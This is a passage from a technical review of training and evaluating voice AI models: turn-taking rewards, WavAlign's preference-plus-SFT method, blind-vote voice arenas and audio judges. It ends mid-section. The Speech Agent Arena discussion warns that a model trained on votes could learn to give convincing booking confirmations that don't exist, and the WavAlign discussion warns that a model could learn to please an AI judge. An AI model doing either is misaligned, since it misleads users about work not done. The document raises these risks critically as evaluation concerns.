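| Answers when the user finishes | Moshi | 74% → 96% | 39% → 99% |
| | PersonaPlex | 96% → 98% | 88% → 85% |
| Delay after an interruption | Moshi | 1.38 s → 0.41 s | 0.85 s → 0.53 s |
| | PersonaPlex | 0.27 s → 0.22 s | 0.71 s → 0.53 s |
| Content after an interruption (0–5) | Moshi | 3.44 → 3.63 | 3.77 → 3.98 |
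| | PersonaPlex | 4.50 → 4.53 | 2.69 → 3.43 |

The trained Moshi responded faster to interruptions in both tests, but its behavior during pauses improved in only one. On a separate set of synthetic pauses, it spoke in every item in the second test, compared with 31% in the first.

Differences in setup probably explain part of this. Moshi tends to open with a greeting, so Kyutai's team played three seconds of silence before the user's audio to leave room for it, according to the model card for *moshika-rl-seamless*. Jung and colleagues started the user's audio immediately, so a greeting could count as talking over the user. Real users may also start talking immediately, and a model that takes turns well only after three seconds of silence hasn't fully learned when to speak.

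Jung and colleagues also propose a different training method, which separates the decision to produce a word at each step from the choice of word. Timing rewards adjust that decision, and a text model's score for content adjusts the word choice. If a reply comes late, the method penalizes the steps the model spent waiting rather than the moment it spoke. On Moshi, this reduced speaking during natural pauses to 31%, compared with 45% for the team's own version of the Kyutai method. Without the content reward, the score for replies after interruptions fell from 4.08 to 2.33.

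The settings that worked for Moshi made PersonaPlex almost silent, so the team had to give more weight to starting a reply.

In *Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared this kind of training with preference pairs, using a different full-duplex model trained on timing alone. For the pairs, they used DPO, with the best-scoring attempt in each group as the preferred response and the worst as the rejected one. DPO did less well than GRPO on most timing measures, especially on stopping when the user interrupted. Li and colleagues think this is because a pair uses only the two extremes, while GRPO learns from every attempt in the group. Their comparison favors GRPO when software can score timing automatically, but it is weaker evidence for human judgments, which are much easier to collect as comparisons.

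### Whose timing is right?

These projects still don't show that people prefer the new timing. Ohashi and colleagues used only automatic tests, including live conversations with another voice model, and plan to involve people later. Li and colleagues write that better timing scores lead to a better user experience, but their evidence comes from Gemini 3.0 Pro, not from users. Gemini read transcripts and timestamps, and chose their model over the version without timing training in 77% of comparisons on Fisher.

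Human recordings are a reasonable starting point for timing, but they show what one person did, not what the other wanted. Li and colleagues acknowledge that people, languages and situations differ, so there is no single correct moment to speak. People also expect different things from friends and assistants. Someone may enjoy a friend's interruption but would be irritated by one from software reading out a recipe.

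*Reference-Guided Turn-Taking Style Transfer for Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to adjust this after training. In Moshi, its reinforcement-learning version and PersonaPlex, the team found a pattern of internal activity that predicts when the model is about to speak. Strengthening or weakening the pattern changed the share of time the models talked, from 6–12% at the lowest setting to 42–61% at the highest. The team then tried to match the speaking habits of 568 people, using a five-minute recording of each. The best single setting for everyone was no better than leaving the model unchanged, because some people talk more than the model does and others less. A separate setting for each person worked better.

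This is evidence against one ideal timing for all users, but the experiment made the models talk like particular people, and a talkative person may well want an assistant that mostly listens. To learn which timing users prefer, a developer could let them try several settings in conversation and use their choices as preference data.

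## WavAlign: training what a model says and how it sounds

Wu and colleagues left audio tokens out of Moshi's preference loss because including them made training unstable. *WavAlign*, an April 2026 paper mainly from Zhejiang University and Alibaba, investigates the cause of the instability and proposes a method that uses preferences to improve a reply's words and examples to improve its sound.

### One choice, hundreds of tokens

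Moshi's codec, Mimi, produces 100 audio tokens a second, while English speech contains three or four text tokens a second. A five-second reply therefore has about 500 audio tokens and 18 text tokens. If a rater prefers this reply to another, ordinary DPO training adjusts the probabilities of all 518 tokens based on that single choice, and about 97% of those tokens are audio.

Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg. One reply gives the right time in a flat voice, and the other gives the wrong time in a lively one. A rater who picks the first is responding to a couple of text tokens, but the loss also makes the flat voice more likely and the lively voice less likely. Over many pairs, these unintended effects partly cancel out, as long as correct answers don't tend to have flatter voices. The remaining noise falls mostly on the tokens that control rhythm, pitch and timbre.

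The imbalance depends on the codec. The model in *Kimi-Audio Technical Report* (2025) uses one audio token per step at 12.5 steps a second, so the same reply would have about 63 audio tokens. Other codecs in the survey *Discrete Audio Tokens* (2025) run at 50 or 75 steps a second. *Rethinking Speech Codecs* (2026) proposes training codecs to use fewer steps, closer to the rate of text. Each verdict would then apply to fewer tokens, but it would still cover both words and voice.

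Training can treat the two kinds of token differently because the log-probability of a reply is a sum:

log P(y^T, y^S | x) = Σ_i log P(y_i^T | c_i^T) + Σ_j log P(y_j^S | c_j^S)

Here x is the user's input, y^T the text tokens, y^S the speech tokens, and c the context the model uses to predict each token. A loss can include either sum or both.

### Why sound is hard to learn from preferences

WavAlign studies two open models. VITA-Audio produces one sequence that alternates between text and audio tokens. Kimi-Audio has shared layers that split into separate branches for text and audio.

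WavAlign first tested whether an AI judge could supply useful scores. Two models, VITA-Audio and Kimi-Audio, answered each of 40 prompts about eight times. People rated the content from a transcript and the delivery from the audio, both from 1 to 5, and five AI judges also scored both. WavAlign then compared how people and judges ranked the replies to each prompt, using a correlation that is 1 when the orders match and 0 when they are unrelated. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the judge later used in training, the correlation for content was 0.50 on VITA-Audio and 0.58 on Kimi-Audio, and for delivery it was 0.15 and 0.29. Gemini 3 Flash matched people's rankings more closely, with 0.70 for content on both models and 0.29 and 0.51 for delivery.

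The judges may be only part of the problem. People's scores for VITA-Audio's replies to the same prompt varied less for sound (variance 0.39) than for content (1.07), and small differences are harder for anyone to rank. The comparison also lacks a figure for how well the human raters agreed with each other about sound.

Methods that learn from a model's own attempts struggle when those attempts sound alike. If they all sound equally dull, there is no good one to reinforce, and a weak model rarely produces one by luck.

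The team also measured the gradients, which show how to change the model's parameters to reduce the loss, separately for text and speech tokens. Under preference training, the text gradients were much larger than the speech gradients. On average, they pointed in nearly unrelated directions, so a change that improves the words may not improve the voice. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce example replies, changed token probabilities more, and more consistently, than preference training did. The team concluded that SFT should shape the sound and preferences should refine the words.

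### How the method works

Each training step has four parts:

1. The model gives four spoken replies to a prompt.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro listens to them and gives each a score from 1 to 5.
3. GRPO, the method Ohashi and colleagues used for timing, compares the scores within the group and adjusts the probabilities of the text tokens only.
4. SFT trains the model to reproduce an example reply, including its text and audio tokens.

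The total loss is a weighted mixture:

L = (1 − λ) L_SFT + λ L_GRPO(text)

The weight λ depends on the four scores, R:

λ_raw = 0.8 × σ(k(R_max − 3)) × Var(R)/4

R_max is the best score in the group, and σ is the same function as in the DPO loss. The σ term is small unless at least one reply is acceptable, and k sets how sharply it rises with R_max. Var(R) is the variance of the scores, which can't exceed 4 on this scale. If k is 1, scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5 give a weight of 0.22. Four scores of 4 give a weight of zero, because no reply scored higher than another. SFT keeps at least a fifth of the total weight.

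Because four replies are a small sample, the weight would jump around from step to step. The team smooths it by combining a tenth of the new value with nine-tenths of the previous one:

λ_t = 0.1 λ_raw + 0.9 λ_(t−1)

The weight started at about 0.1 to 0.2 and settled between 0.35 and 0.55. A weight of 0.45 requires a variance of at least 2.25, which is the variance of the scores 2, 2, 5 and 5. The judge's scores for replies to the same prompt must therefore have kept varying widely, with about twice the variance of people's scores for content.

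WavAlign updates words and voice separately, but it prompts Gemini for a single score that covers both content and delivery. If a reply has good words but a poor voice, its low score makes those words less likely. The team had also written a prompt for scoring content alone, which seems a better match for an update that changes only the words.

### Results on two models

The training set had 13,510 items, including math problems, science questions, general requests, and exercises in controlling emotion, volume and pace. For the DPO versions, an AI judge scored eight replies to each prompt, weighting content and sound equally. The best and worst replies became a preference pair if their scores differed by at least half a point.

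The table shows the average on OpenAudioBench, which tests knowledge and reasoning, and on VStyle, which scores expressive speech from 1 to 5:

| Training | VITA, knowledge | VITA, expression | Kimi, knowledge | Kimi, expression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | 2.55 | 69.1 | 2.56 |
| SFT | 50.7 | 2.59 | 64.9 | 2.71 |
| DPO, all tokens | 35.1 | 1.22 | 61.8 | 1.70 |
| DPO, text tokens | 54.4 | 2.56 | – | – |
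| GRPO, all tokens | 55.4 | 2.43 | 69.2 | 2.65 |
| GRPO, text tokens | 56.2 | 2.56 | – | – |
| *WavAlign* mixture | 57.6 | 2.91 | 70.8 | 2.90 |

DPO on all tokens badly damaged both models. Limiting DPO to text tokens avoided most of the damage on VITA-Audio but brought no clear gain, and the model's score on a test of harmful requests still fell from 94.1 to 71.3. Applying preference training only to text doesn't protect a model from poor preference labels.

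With GRPO, it mattered much less which tokens were updated. Updating all of them even made Kimi-Audio slightly more expressive. The mixture did best on both averages. On VoiceBench, a third benchmark, it improved all nine of VITA-Audio's scores and eight of Kimi-Audio's.

The expression results need some caution because Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied both the training scores and the VStyle scores. A model could learn to produce what Gemini scores highly without sounding better to people. A blind listening test on VITA-Audio provides some reassurance. Three people compared the trained and original models on each item, and the majority found the trained model more natural on 66% of items and less natural on 20%. For helpfulness, the figures were 64% and 20%. The paper gives the number of items as 80 in one place and 40 in another, but the percentages fit only 80. Listeners didn't compare the mixture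 with SFT or text-only GRPO, so the test supports the training method as a whole but doesn't show which part produced the improvement.

The ablations, which change one part at a time, give more detail. Here "reasoning" is the average of four VoiceBench tests on VITA-Audio:

| Tokens in preference update | Preference weight | Reasoning | Expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 51.85 | 2.55 |
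| All | Fixed at 0.5 | 48.70 | 2.48 |
| All | Adaptive | 48.84 | 2.50 |
| Text | Fixed at 0.3 | 49.94 | 2.72 |
| Text | Fixed at 0.5 | 52.60 | 2.60 |
| Text | Adaptive, no smoothing | 53.15 | 2.53 |
| Text | Adaptive, smoothed | 55.24 | 2.92 |

The mixture did worse than no training when the preference signal updated all tokens. The adaptive weight helped only when it was smoothed, and raising the smoothing from 0.9 to 0.99 cut the reasoning score to 50.95. Using eight replies per prompt instead of four raised reasoning to 57.19 but left expression at 2.90, which is consistent with the preference signal mainly improving words.

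The adaptive weight settled close to 0.5 but did much better than a fixed weight of 0.5, possibly because it started low and rose later. Training with a weight that rises on a preset schedule would test whether the weight needs to depend on the model's samples.

### Two earlier approaches

In 2024, two projects each addressed half of this problem. *Align-SLM* worked on content. Its base model, TWIST, continues a spoken passage without producing any text. Whisper, a speech recognition program, transcribed several continuations, and the text model Mistral 7B scored the transcripts from 1 to 5. At first, a preferred continuation had to score at least 3 and a rejected one at most 1. A later round raised these limits to 4 and 2. Highly repetitive continuations counted as rejected.

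DPO then raised the larger model's score on choosing the fitting end of a spoken story from 75.4% to 83.8%, and to 86.8% with more data and the later round. Predicted audio quality hardly changed in the smaller model and rose from 3.80 to 4.08 in the larger one, so a preference loss on speech tokens doesn't have to reduce audio quality. Here the tokens mostly encoded content, and separate software turned them into a voice, so the labels matched what the tokens controlled.

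*SpeechAlign* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) focused on how speech sounds. It converted 50,000 recordings of people reading aloud to tokens and used a speech generator to read the same texts. It always labeled the tokens from the real recording as the preferred response. As a check, people compared 100 pairs and favored the real version in 71%, the synthetic one in 8%, and neither in 21%.

After three rounds of DPO, with new synthetic speech each time, the word error rate fell from 7.2% to 6.0%. This rate is the number of mistakes in a transcript of the speech divided by the number of words in the intended text. Listeners' quality ratings rose from 3.20 to 3.73 out of 5. Further SFT on the same recordings raised the error rate to 8.0%, so the improvement depended on contrasting the recordings with the model's own speech. A fourth round of DPO reduced performance, perhaps because the synthetic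 speech had become too similar to the real speech.

In *SpeechAlign*, DPO on audio tokens did better than SFT, which complicates the view that SFT should handle sound. Both responses in each *SpeechAlign* pair had the same words, so the labels compared only the speech, while the labels for full-token DPO in *WavAlign* mixed content with delivery.

### When an expert supplies the preferred speech

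In October, Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026) found in *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* that better recordings don't always make better training data. Their "experts" were LibriTTS, a collection of human recordings, and Qwen3-TTS, a strong speech generator. They used the expert's version of a sentence as the preferred response and a "student" model's attempt as the rejected one.

The team trained two students, CosyVoice and GPT-SoVITS, with DPO and three related losses. Two of these, APO-zero and NCA, score the preferred and rejected responses separately instead of using only the difference. The table shows word error rates, where lower is better:

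| Student | Expert | Before | DPO | APO-zero | NCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice | Human recordings | 3.87% | 4.59% | 3.73% | 3.76% |
| CosyVoice | Qwen3-TTS | 3.87% | 3.27% | 3.32% | 3.62% |
| GPT-SoVITS | Human recordings | 9.50% | 18.12% | 11.78% | 9.71% |
| GPT-SoVITS | Qwen3-TTS | 9.50% | 7.54% | 6.73% | 7.20% |

The synthetic expert was the better teacher in every case. One likely reason is that a student can learn only from speech converted into its own tokens. For CosyVoice, this conversion removed most of the human recordings' advantage in clarity, but the error rate for Qwen3-TTS rose only from 2.7% to 2.9%.

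DPO was also sensitive to β, which controls how close the model stays to its earlier version. With human recordings, reducing β from 0.1 to 0.01 raised CosyVoice's error rate to 29.78% under DPO, while the rate stayed below 4% under APO-zero and NCA.

A gentler method, in which the preferred response starts with the expert's speech and the student finishes it, limited the damage from human recordings. CosyVoice's error rate using DPO with this method was 4.26%, still worse than before training. With Qwen3-TTS, the same method eliminated the improvement.

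The training figures also don't clearly show whether a student is improving. After DPO with Qwen3-TTS as the expert, CosyVoice assigned a lower probability to the expert's speech, yet its own speech became easier to understand. This is possible because DPO only requires the rejected response to lose more probability than the preferred one. CosyVoice's voice also became slightly less like the speaker it was meant to imitate. Software made all of these measurements, so the study doesn't show whether listeners would prefer the result.

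### When good delivery depends on the words

These studies give stronger support for labeling words and sound separately than for keeping preferences away from audio. Arora and colleagues also succeeded with pairs that kept the text fixed and varied the speech. *WavAlign* didn't test such pairs, so clean labels might let preferences improve the voice of its models too.

Restricting preference updates to text is less of a limitation if the voice follows the words, and to some extent it does. Long, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *VITA-Audio* with a Chinese character that has two pronunciations. While the model was speaking the word, they hid from it the internal representations of all the other text. It still chose the right pronunciation, because the representation of that word already contained the context. When they hid all the text, including that word, the model babbled.

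Improving a response's wording can also improve its delivery somewhat. In *WavAlign*, text-only DPO raised VITA-Audio's empathy score from 4.01 to 4.38, while SFT lowered it to 3.42. Either the voice adapted to the kinder wording or Gemini's scores reflected the wording itself.

But the same words can suit one voice and not another. Suppose a user says their dog has died, and the model offers the same condolences twice, once gently and once cheerfully. The judge gives the gentle reply 5 and the cheerful one 2. GRPO on text tokens makes the words more likely because of the first reply and less likely because of the second. These updates nearly cancel, so the model learns nothing from the preference loss about which voice to use. It can learn to use the gentle voice only if the SFT examples include a similar case.

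Jokes, warnings and apologies raise the same difficulty. A developer could address it by choosing the words first and then asking listeners to compare several ways of saying them to that user. The model's own samples may sound too similar for a useful comparison, so some alternatives would have to come from actors or from a speech generator given instructions about tone.

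## Voice arenas: rankings from blind comparisons

The San Diego raters judged answers to other people's messages, but voters in a public arena judge answers to their own. They speak to two models without knowing which is which, then vote for the one they prefer. The operator turns thousands of votes into a ranking. Three such arenas now cover voice models, and they differ in how much speech voters hear.

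The earliest, Talk Arena, comes from a group of mainly academic researchers. In *Mind the Gap! Static and Interactive Evaluations of Large Audio Models* (Li, Held and colleagues, 2025), people asked for something aloud and then read two written answers. Scale AI, a data-labeling company, launched the second in March 2026. It places comparisons inside conversations that users are already having (Gosai, Gu and colleagues, *Voice Showdown*, 2026). The testing company Artificial Analysis opened the third in August. According to its *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026), participants carry out the same task by voice with two models whose identities are hidden.

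| | Talk Arena | Voice Showdown | Speech Agent Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who speaks | 484 paid people in the US | Unpaid users of Scale's chat platform | Paid, screened participants |
| What they say | Any request they like | Whatever they were already discussing | An assigned task, once to each model |
| What they receive | Two written answers | Two spoken answers with transcripts | Two live calls |
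| How much they must hear | Nothing | Three seconds of each answer | Both calls |
| What they choose | The better answer or no preference | The better answer or a tie, then what was wrong with the loser | The better call, with no ties |

Voice Showdown also has a separate ranking for spoken prompts with written answers.

### Spoken questions, written answers

Talk Arena compared six systems. Five were audio models that took in speech directly, and the sixth was a pipeline in which Whisper transcribed the request and Llama 3 8B, a small text model, answered the transcript. The team recruited 50 people for each of the 15 possible pairings, and each person voted ten times, for a total of 7,500 votes.

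The pipeline won, even though its text model never received the speaker's tone of voice. Li and colleagues think it won because few requests depended on tone. Of the 100 requests they listened to, half asked for knowledge, 17 asked for advice, 10 asked for a task and 16 were chat.

The written answers probably mattered too. In a sample of 100 explanations, 31% mentioned the level of detail, the most common reason, followed by helpfulness at 24%. San Diego's readers also used the word "detail" more than its listeners did. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their setup may have penalized GPT-4o, the only one of the six models tuned to answer in speech, and advise developers to adjust a model's style to the form of its output. Talk Arena therefore ranks how well models understand speech and write a reply, which is only part of what a voice assistant does.

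The team also tested whether 20 existing speech benchmarks could predict the ranking. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings order every pair of systems the same way, 0 if they match on half the pairs, and −1 if they match on none. No benchmark scored above 0.33. With six systems, that score means ordering ten of the 15 pairs the same way the voters did, compared with the seven or eight expected from guessing.

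Together, the benchmarks explained only 30% of the variation in votes, and just two had a significant positive link with preference. One tested how well models answer spoken questions, which they could do from a transcript. The other tested how well they guess a speaker's age. Every model did worse than chance on that test, so its link with preference is unlikely to reflect a useful skill.

Six systems are too few for precise correlations, and these models date from 2024. Still, voters liked the pipeline best even though it came first on none of the 14 types of benchmark task. GPT-4o came first on six, more than any other model.

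### Why users reject a spoken answer

Voice Showdown runs on ChatLab, where people talk to a model of their choice. On fewer than 5% of spoken prompts, users get two answers and must compare them. Unlike paid participants, these users asked because they wanted an answer. About 40% of prompts are chitchat, and more than a third of comparisons are in languages other than English.

Users would recognize the voice of the model they were already talking to, so the platform gives that model a new voice for the comparison and gives the other model a voice of the same gender. With these controls, Gosai and colleagues found no systematic preference for the user's current model. Their public ranking combines all of a model's voices into one rating, so it doesn't show how much a company could gain by changing the voice. They analyze individual voices separately for the companies that make the models.

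The three-second rule is weak because, at 150 words a minute, users hear only seven or eight words in three seconds. That is enough to form an impression of the voice but rarely enough to hear the answer. Users can read the rest in the transcript beside the audio. Some evidently do, since visual formatting still slightly helps a spoken answer win, though much less than it helps a written one.

In Showdown, the answer that plays first has a slight advantage, while in San Diego the second did. Perhaps some Showdown users hear all of the first answer but only part of the second, whereas the San Diego listeners had to finish both.

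Showdown users also preferred longer, more detailed spoken answers. After a statistical adjustment for length and formatting, GPT-4o Audio moved from one point behind Gemini 2.5 Flash Audio to 27 points ahead. This adjustment treats length purely as a distortion, which may be wrong. Users can also see how long each answer is from the transcript, so people who only listen may not share their preference for longer ones.

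After voting on spoken answers, users can tick one or more faults in the losing one (mishearing, insufficient content, or worse sound). Mishearing is the most common fault early in a conversation. Insufficient content accounts for 23% of failures on the first turn but 43% from the eleventh turn on, when it becomes the most common. Similarly, mishearing is the most common fault for prompts under 10 seconds, at 38% of failures, and insufficient content is the most common for prompts over 40 seconds, at 31%.

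A short opening remark gives a model little context to work out an unclear word, and a long conversation gives it more to keep track of. But these figures are shares of all failures, so the share for content could rise just because mishearing becomes rarer. Users whom a model keeps mishearing may also give up before the eleventh turn. Whatever the reason, a developer who collects preference pairs only from opening turns will get few examples of the failures that matter later.

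The reasons also show that models with similar ratings can fail in different ways and need different fixes. A preference label alone would record all of these failures as losses. Mishearing accounted for 51% of GPT Realtime 1.5's failures. For example, one user who mentioned an interview with "Quest Management" received information about "Risk Management." The model also answered about a fifth of non-English prompts in English. Qwen 3 Omni failed mainly because of how its speech sounded.

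### From an Elo gap to a win rate

All three arenas use the Bradley–Terry formula, the one behind most reward models, but they give a score to each model instead of each response. Scale and Artificial Analysis report these scores as Elo ratings, a scale best known from chess. On the usual version of it, the chance that people prefer model A to model B is:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

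A system rated R_A should be preferred to one rated R_B in a fraction 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)) of comparisons. When Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard* launched, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, set to minimal reasoning, led with a rating of 1046, and Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 had 908. With that 138-point gap, people should prefer the Gemini model in about 69 of 100 comparisons with Grok. Each rating has a margin of error of about 30 points, so anything from 64 to 74 would be plausible.

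Ratings from different arenas can't be compared, because Artificial Analysis fixes GPT-Realtime-1.5 at 1000, while Scale fixes Qwen 3 Omni at 1000.

A single rating also doesn't show how particular models fare against each other. In Voice Showdown, GPT Realtime is rated 42 points above its successor, GPT Realtime 1.5. That gap predicts that GPT Realtime will win 56% of their head-to-head comparisons, but it won about three-quarters.

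### The favorite failed a quarter of its tasks

Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Overview* gives the example of a new dental patient who wants a check-up on Tuesday at 9:30 or, failing that, on the earliest free morning. The participant calls each model in turn, gives a member number, and asks to hear the booking read back. To succeed, the model must send the clinic's booking system a correct request, known as a tool call. Fifteen of the arena's 35 scenarios require tool calls. In the other 20, the caller only wants information, such as a pool's Sunday hours.

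In Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*, one AI judge checks whether the caller stuck to the task, then a second checks the tool calls. The conversation doesn't count if the caller dropped the task or the record is unclear.

At launch, the most preferred model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live set to minimal reasoning, completed 74.6% of its tasks. Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 completed the most, 94.7%, but ranked ninth in preference. Across the 21 systems on the launch leaderboard, the rank correlation between preference and task success was only 0.29.

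One likely reason is that callers can't see the tool calls. Artificial Analysis notes that a conversation can sound as though the model has done what the caller asked even when the final tool call failed. "You're booked for Wednesday at nine" sounds the same whether or not the booking exists. A real patient would find out at the clinic, but participants vote as soon as the calls end. A model trained on these votes could learn to give convincing confirmations without getting better at booking.

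Delay is another possible reason, though it can't explain Grok's position. Artificial Analysis reports that ratings generally rise as models respond faster. The favorite took 0.96 seconds to start speaking, while the lowest-rated model, Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus, took 1.54. But Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* now appears to list the Grok model as Grok Voice 2.0, with a delay of 0.70 seconds, shorter than the favorite's. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live on high reasoning took 2.99 seconds but came second in preference at launch. In the November 2026 standings, the rank correlation between speed and preference is only about 0.18 across 25 models.

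The published delays may also differ from what callers experienced. Artificial Analysis measures them on spoken reasoning puzzles, which can delay a model's response much longer than a pizza order would.

Better turn-taking doesn't seem to explain the preference either. On an automatic test of pauses, interruptions and sounds such as "mm-hmm," the favorite scored 72.3%, the lowest of any tested model with an arena rating. Developers who train models on automatic timing rewards, as Kyutai did with Moshi, can't assume that callers will like the result more.

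Artificial Analysis also reviewed some conversations and found that the popular models tended to sound more natural and make fewer odd noises. Thoroughness may also count against a model, because checking details takes time. In the demonstration recordings of the dental booking, Grok's call lasts 3:10 and the favorite's lasts 2:12, but there is only one recording of each.

Part of the gap may come from how Artificial Analysis calculates the two figures. The overall preference rating includes the 20 scenarios without tool calls, where a model can be pleasant and informative without having to book anything, while task success covers only the other 15. A more direct test would count how often callers preferred a model that failed the task over one that completed it.

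### Standings in November 2026

The newest models have narrowed the gap between preference and task success. The table shows selected models from Artificial Analysis's November leaderboard. GPT-Live-1 appears twice, once with Astra as its background text model and once with Sol.

| Model | Preference (Elo) | Tasks completed | Overall index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, minimal reasoning | 1089 | 74.6% | 64.2 |
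| Gemini 3.8 Live | 1074 | 93.2% | 74.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, high reasoning | 1062 | 71.8% | 72.0 |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 1059 | 94.8% | 86.9 |
| GPT-Live-1 with Sol | 1037 | 90.9% | 80.1 |
| GPT-Live-1 with Astra | 1027 | 87.4% | 83.2 |
| Phonic 1 | 1012 | 92.3% | 87.1 |
| Grok Voice 2.0 | 991 | 94.6% | 81.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking | 966 | 89.1% | 82.6 |

The launch favorite still leads on preference, but by only 30 points over Grok Voice 3.0. That gap predicts that the favorite will win 54 of 100 comparisons between the two. Grok's task completion rate is 20 percentage points higher. Gemini 3.8 Live also does well on both measures. A model can therefore do well on both preference and task completion, though the voting itself doesn't reward completing the task.

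The last column is the average of four scores: spoken reasoning, simulated customer service, arena preference and task success. Press coverage tends to focus on this number. Riley (2026), in *Grok Voice 3.0 from SpaceXSI outscores OpenAI and Google on speech-to-speech index*, reported that Grok scored 86.9 and Gemini 3.8 Live scored 82.6. The Gemini score is for the Extended Thinking version. Based on their votes, callers would choose the ordinary version over that one about 65% of the time, and the ordinary version also completes more of their tasks. But its index is eight points lower, mostly because it did much worse in the customer-service test, where software plays the caller.

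Preference has little influence on the index because of how Artificial Analysis converts Elo ratings. The company turns each rating into an expected win rate against a hypothetical model rated 800, so Phonic's 1012 becomes 77% and the favorite's 1089 becomes 84%. Preference makes up a quarter of the index, so that gap is worth less than two points. On the simulated customer-service test, Phonic scored 79.9% and Gemini 3.8 Live scored 30.1%, a gap worth more than 12 points.

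### The case against a single score

Hume AI, a company that sells voice evaluation, published a benchmark called Real World VoiceEQ in July 2026. In *RW-Voice-EQ Bench*, Ayllon, Baird and colleagues (2026) argue that a voice system should have separate scores because an average can hide a serious weakness. The benchmark covers speech recognition, speech generation, voice understanding and conversation. For the conversational part, the team collected 48,053 ratings of 15 speech-to-speech systems in 50 scenarios. Raters listened to recorded responses instead of talking to the systems.

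The scenarios focus on cases where a transcript isn't enough. Hume's launch post, *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* (2026), gives the example of a customer who hesitantly says "yes" when a bank's voice agent asks whether they recognize a suspicious payment.

No system led on all five conversational dimensions. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live was best at responding when a speaker's tone conflicted with their words and at steering angry callers back to their problem. A cascade of Deepgram's speech software and GPT-4o mini had the most natural voice. GPT-Realtime-2 ranked in the top five on every dimension except naturalness.

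The fact that different systems lead on different dimensions is weak evidence by itself, because closely matched systems will swap places by chance. For example, Gemini led GPT-Realtime-2 by 3.76 to 3.74 on a five-point scale for responding to a conflicting tone. The published standard deviations measure how much a system's score varied between tests, not how uncertain the score is. Ayllon and colleagues themselves call for larger samples and paired statistical tests.

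The arenas provide stronger evidence for their view. People preferred GPT Realtime to GPT Realtime 1.5 in Voice Showdown but preferred 1.5 in the Speech Agent Arena, and both gaps are larger than the margins of error. Showdown's users speak more than 60 languages and often record short, noisy prompts, which GPT Realtime 1.5 handles badly. Callers in the Speech Agent Arena have an assigned task and may rarely expose that weakness. A single rating for either model would mislead one of these groups.

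Similarly, Deepgram's cascade was the most natural in Hume's tests, but Deepgram's standard voice agent, which also uses GPT-4o mini, ranked twelfth of 21 in preference at the Speech Agent Arena's launch. The two setups may differ in other ways, but a natural voice was not enough to make callers prefer the agent.

An overall vote is still useful because it lets people weigh speed, voice and content for themselves, whereas the operator of an index chooses the weights for them. A developer deciding what to train next also needs the separate scores, because they can't tell from a lost vote which part to fix.

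### The operators' interests

Hume stands to gain if developers believe they need many measurements, because it sells human ratings, automated evaluation and audio models. In *Introducing the first audio-native decision model*, Hume AI claims five of seven leading AI labs as customers. The launch post ends by offering custom evaluations. Hume advises against single scores, but the text-to-speech leaderboard on its *Real World VoiceEQ* page has an "Overall" score.

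Hume also has ties to Google, whose Gemini 3.1 Flash Live had the strongest overall profile in the conversational tests. In January 2026, Hume's chief executive and several engineers joined Google DeepMind as part of a licensing agreement, as eWeek reported in *Google Pulls Top Talent From AI Voice Firm Hume AI* (2026). Raters didn't know which system they were hearing, which limits the risk of bias, and none of the 15 systems was Hume's own.

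Scale sells labeled data to AI developers, and its arena shows where their models need more of that data. Gosai and colleagues write that their recordings can help guide "tailored data collection." The voters are unpaid but get free access to expensive models, according to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025).

Academic arenas can have conflicts of interest too. Members of the Talk Arena team had helped build DiVA and Typhoon, two of the six systems compared, and DiVA came second.

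Blind voting makes it hard for an operator to favor a model directly, but the operator still chooses the tasks, participants and settings. Artificial Analysis, for example, tests commercial cascades either as sold or in a configuration the vendor requests. It has published the full instructions for only one of its 35 scenarios, a dental booking. Keeping the others private makes it harder for developers to train for the test, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the tasks suit some models better than others.

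## AI judges that listen: AudioJudge and the tests of whether they hear

Voice arenas need thousands of people to talk to models and vote. An AI judge that takes in audio could compare far more responses for less money, and some developers already train on such judges' scores, as *WavAlign* did with Gemini's. (The judge that built Moshi's preference pairs worked only from transcripts.) But a judge given audio may still base its verdicts almost entirely on the words, in which case it can at best replace a person reading a transcript.

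### Comparing two clips

*AudioJudge* tested whether general-purpose audio models can judge speech from a prompt, without special training. In the basic version, GPT-4o-Audio receives two clips, writes out its reasoning and names the better one. The team also tried joining the two clips into one recording, with a signal between them, and adding a second recording of four solved examples.

The table shows how often the model answered correctly; guessing would be right half the time. For comparison, two people who had not labeled the original data did the same tasks.

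| Task | Basic prompt | Joined clips and examples | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do two pronunciations match? | 46.0% | 66.5% | 69.5% |
| Which clip is faster? | 46.9% | 55.3% | 77.8% |
| Is it the same speaker? | 61.5% | 70.0% | 83.0% |
| Which English voice is more natural? | 70.5% | 71.0% | 71.0% |
| Which Mandarin clip has better quality? | 70.5% | 74.5% | 78.0% |
| Which Thai clip has better pronunciation? | 65.5% | 64.0% | 77.5% |

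The judge did about as well as people on naturalness in English, and joining the clips brought it close to human performance on pronunciation. It remained poor at judging speed. To find out why, the team used the basic prompt and played each pair in both orders. In 49.2% of pairs, the model called the second clip faster both times, so about half of its answers did not depend on which clip was faster.

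On naturalness, the judge preferred whichever clip came first in 33.5% of pairs and whichever came second in 5%. This position bias grew as the clips became closer in quality. The judge is therefore least reliable when a developer compares two versions of a good voice, because most of those pairs will be close.

Asking for scores instead of a choice made GPT-4o-Audio less accurate. When it rated each clip separately from 1 to 5, its scores identified the better clip only 47% to 53% of the time on the last three tasks in the table.

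### Good rankings from unreliable verdicts

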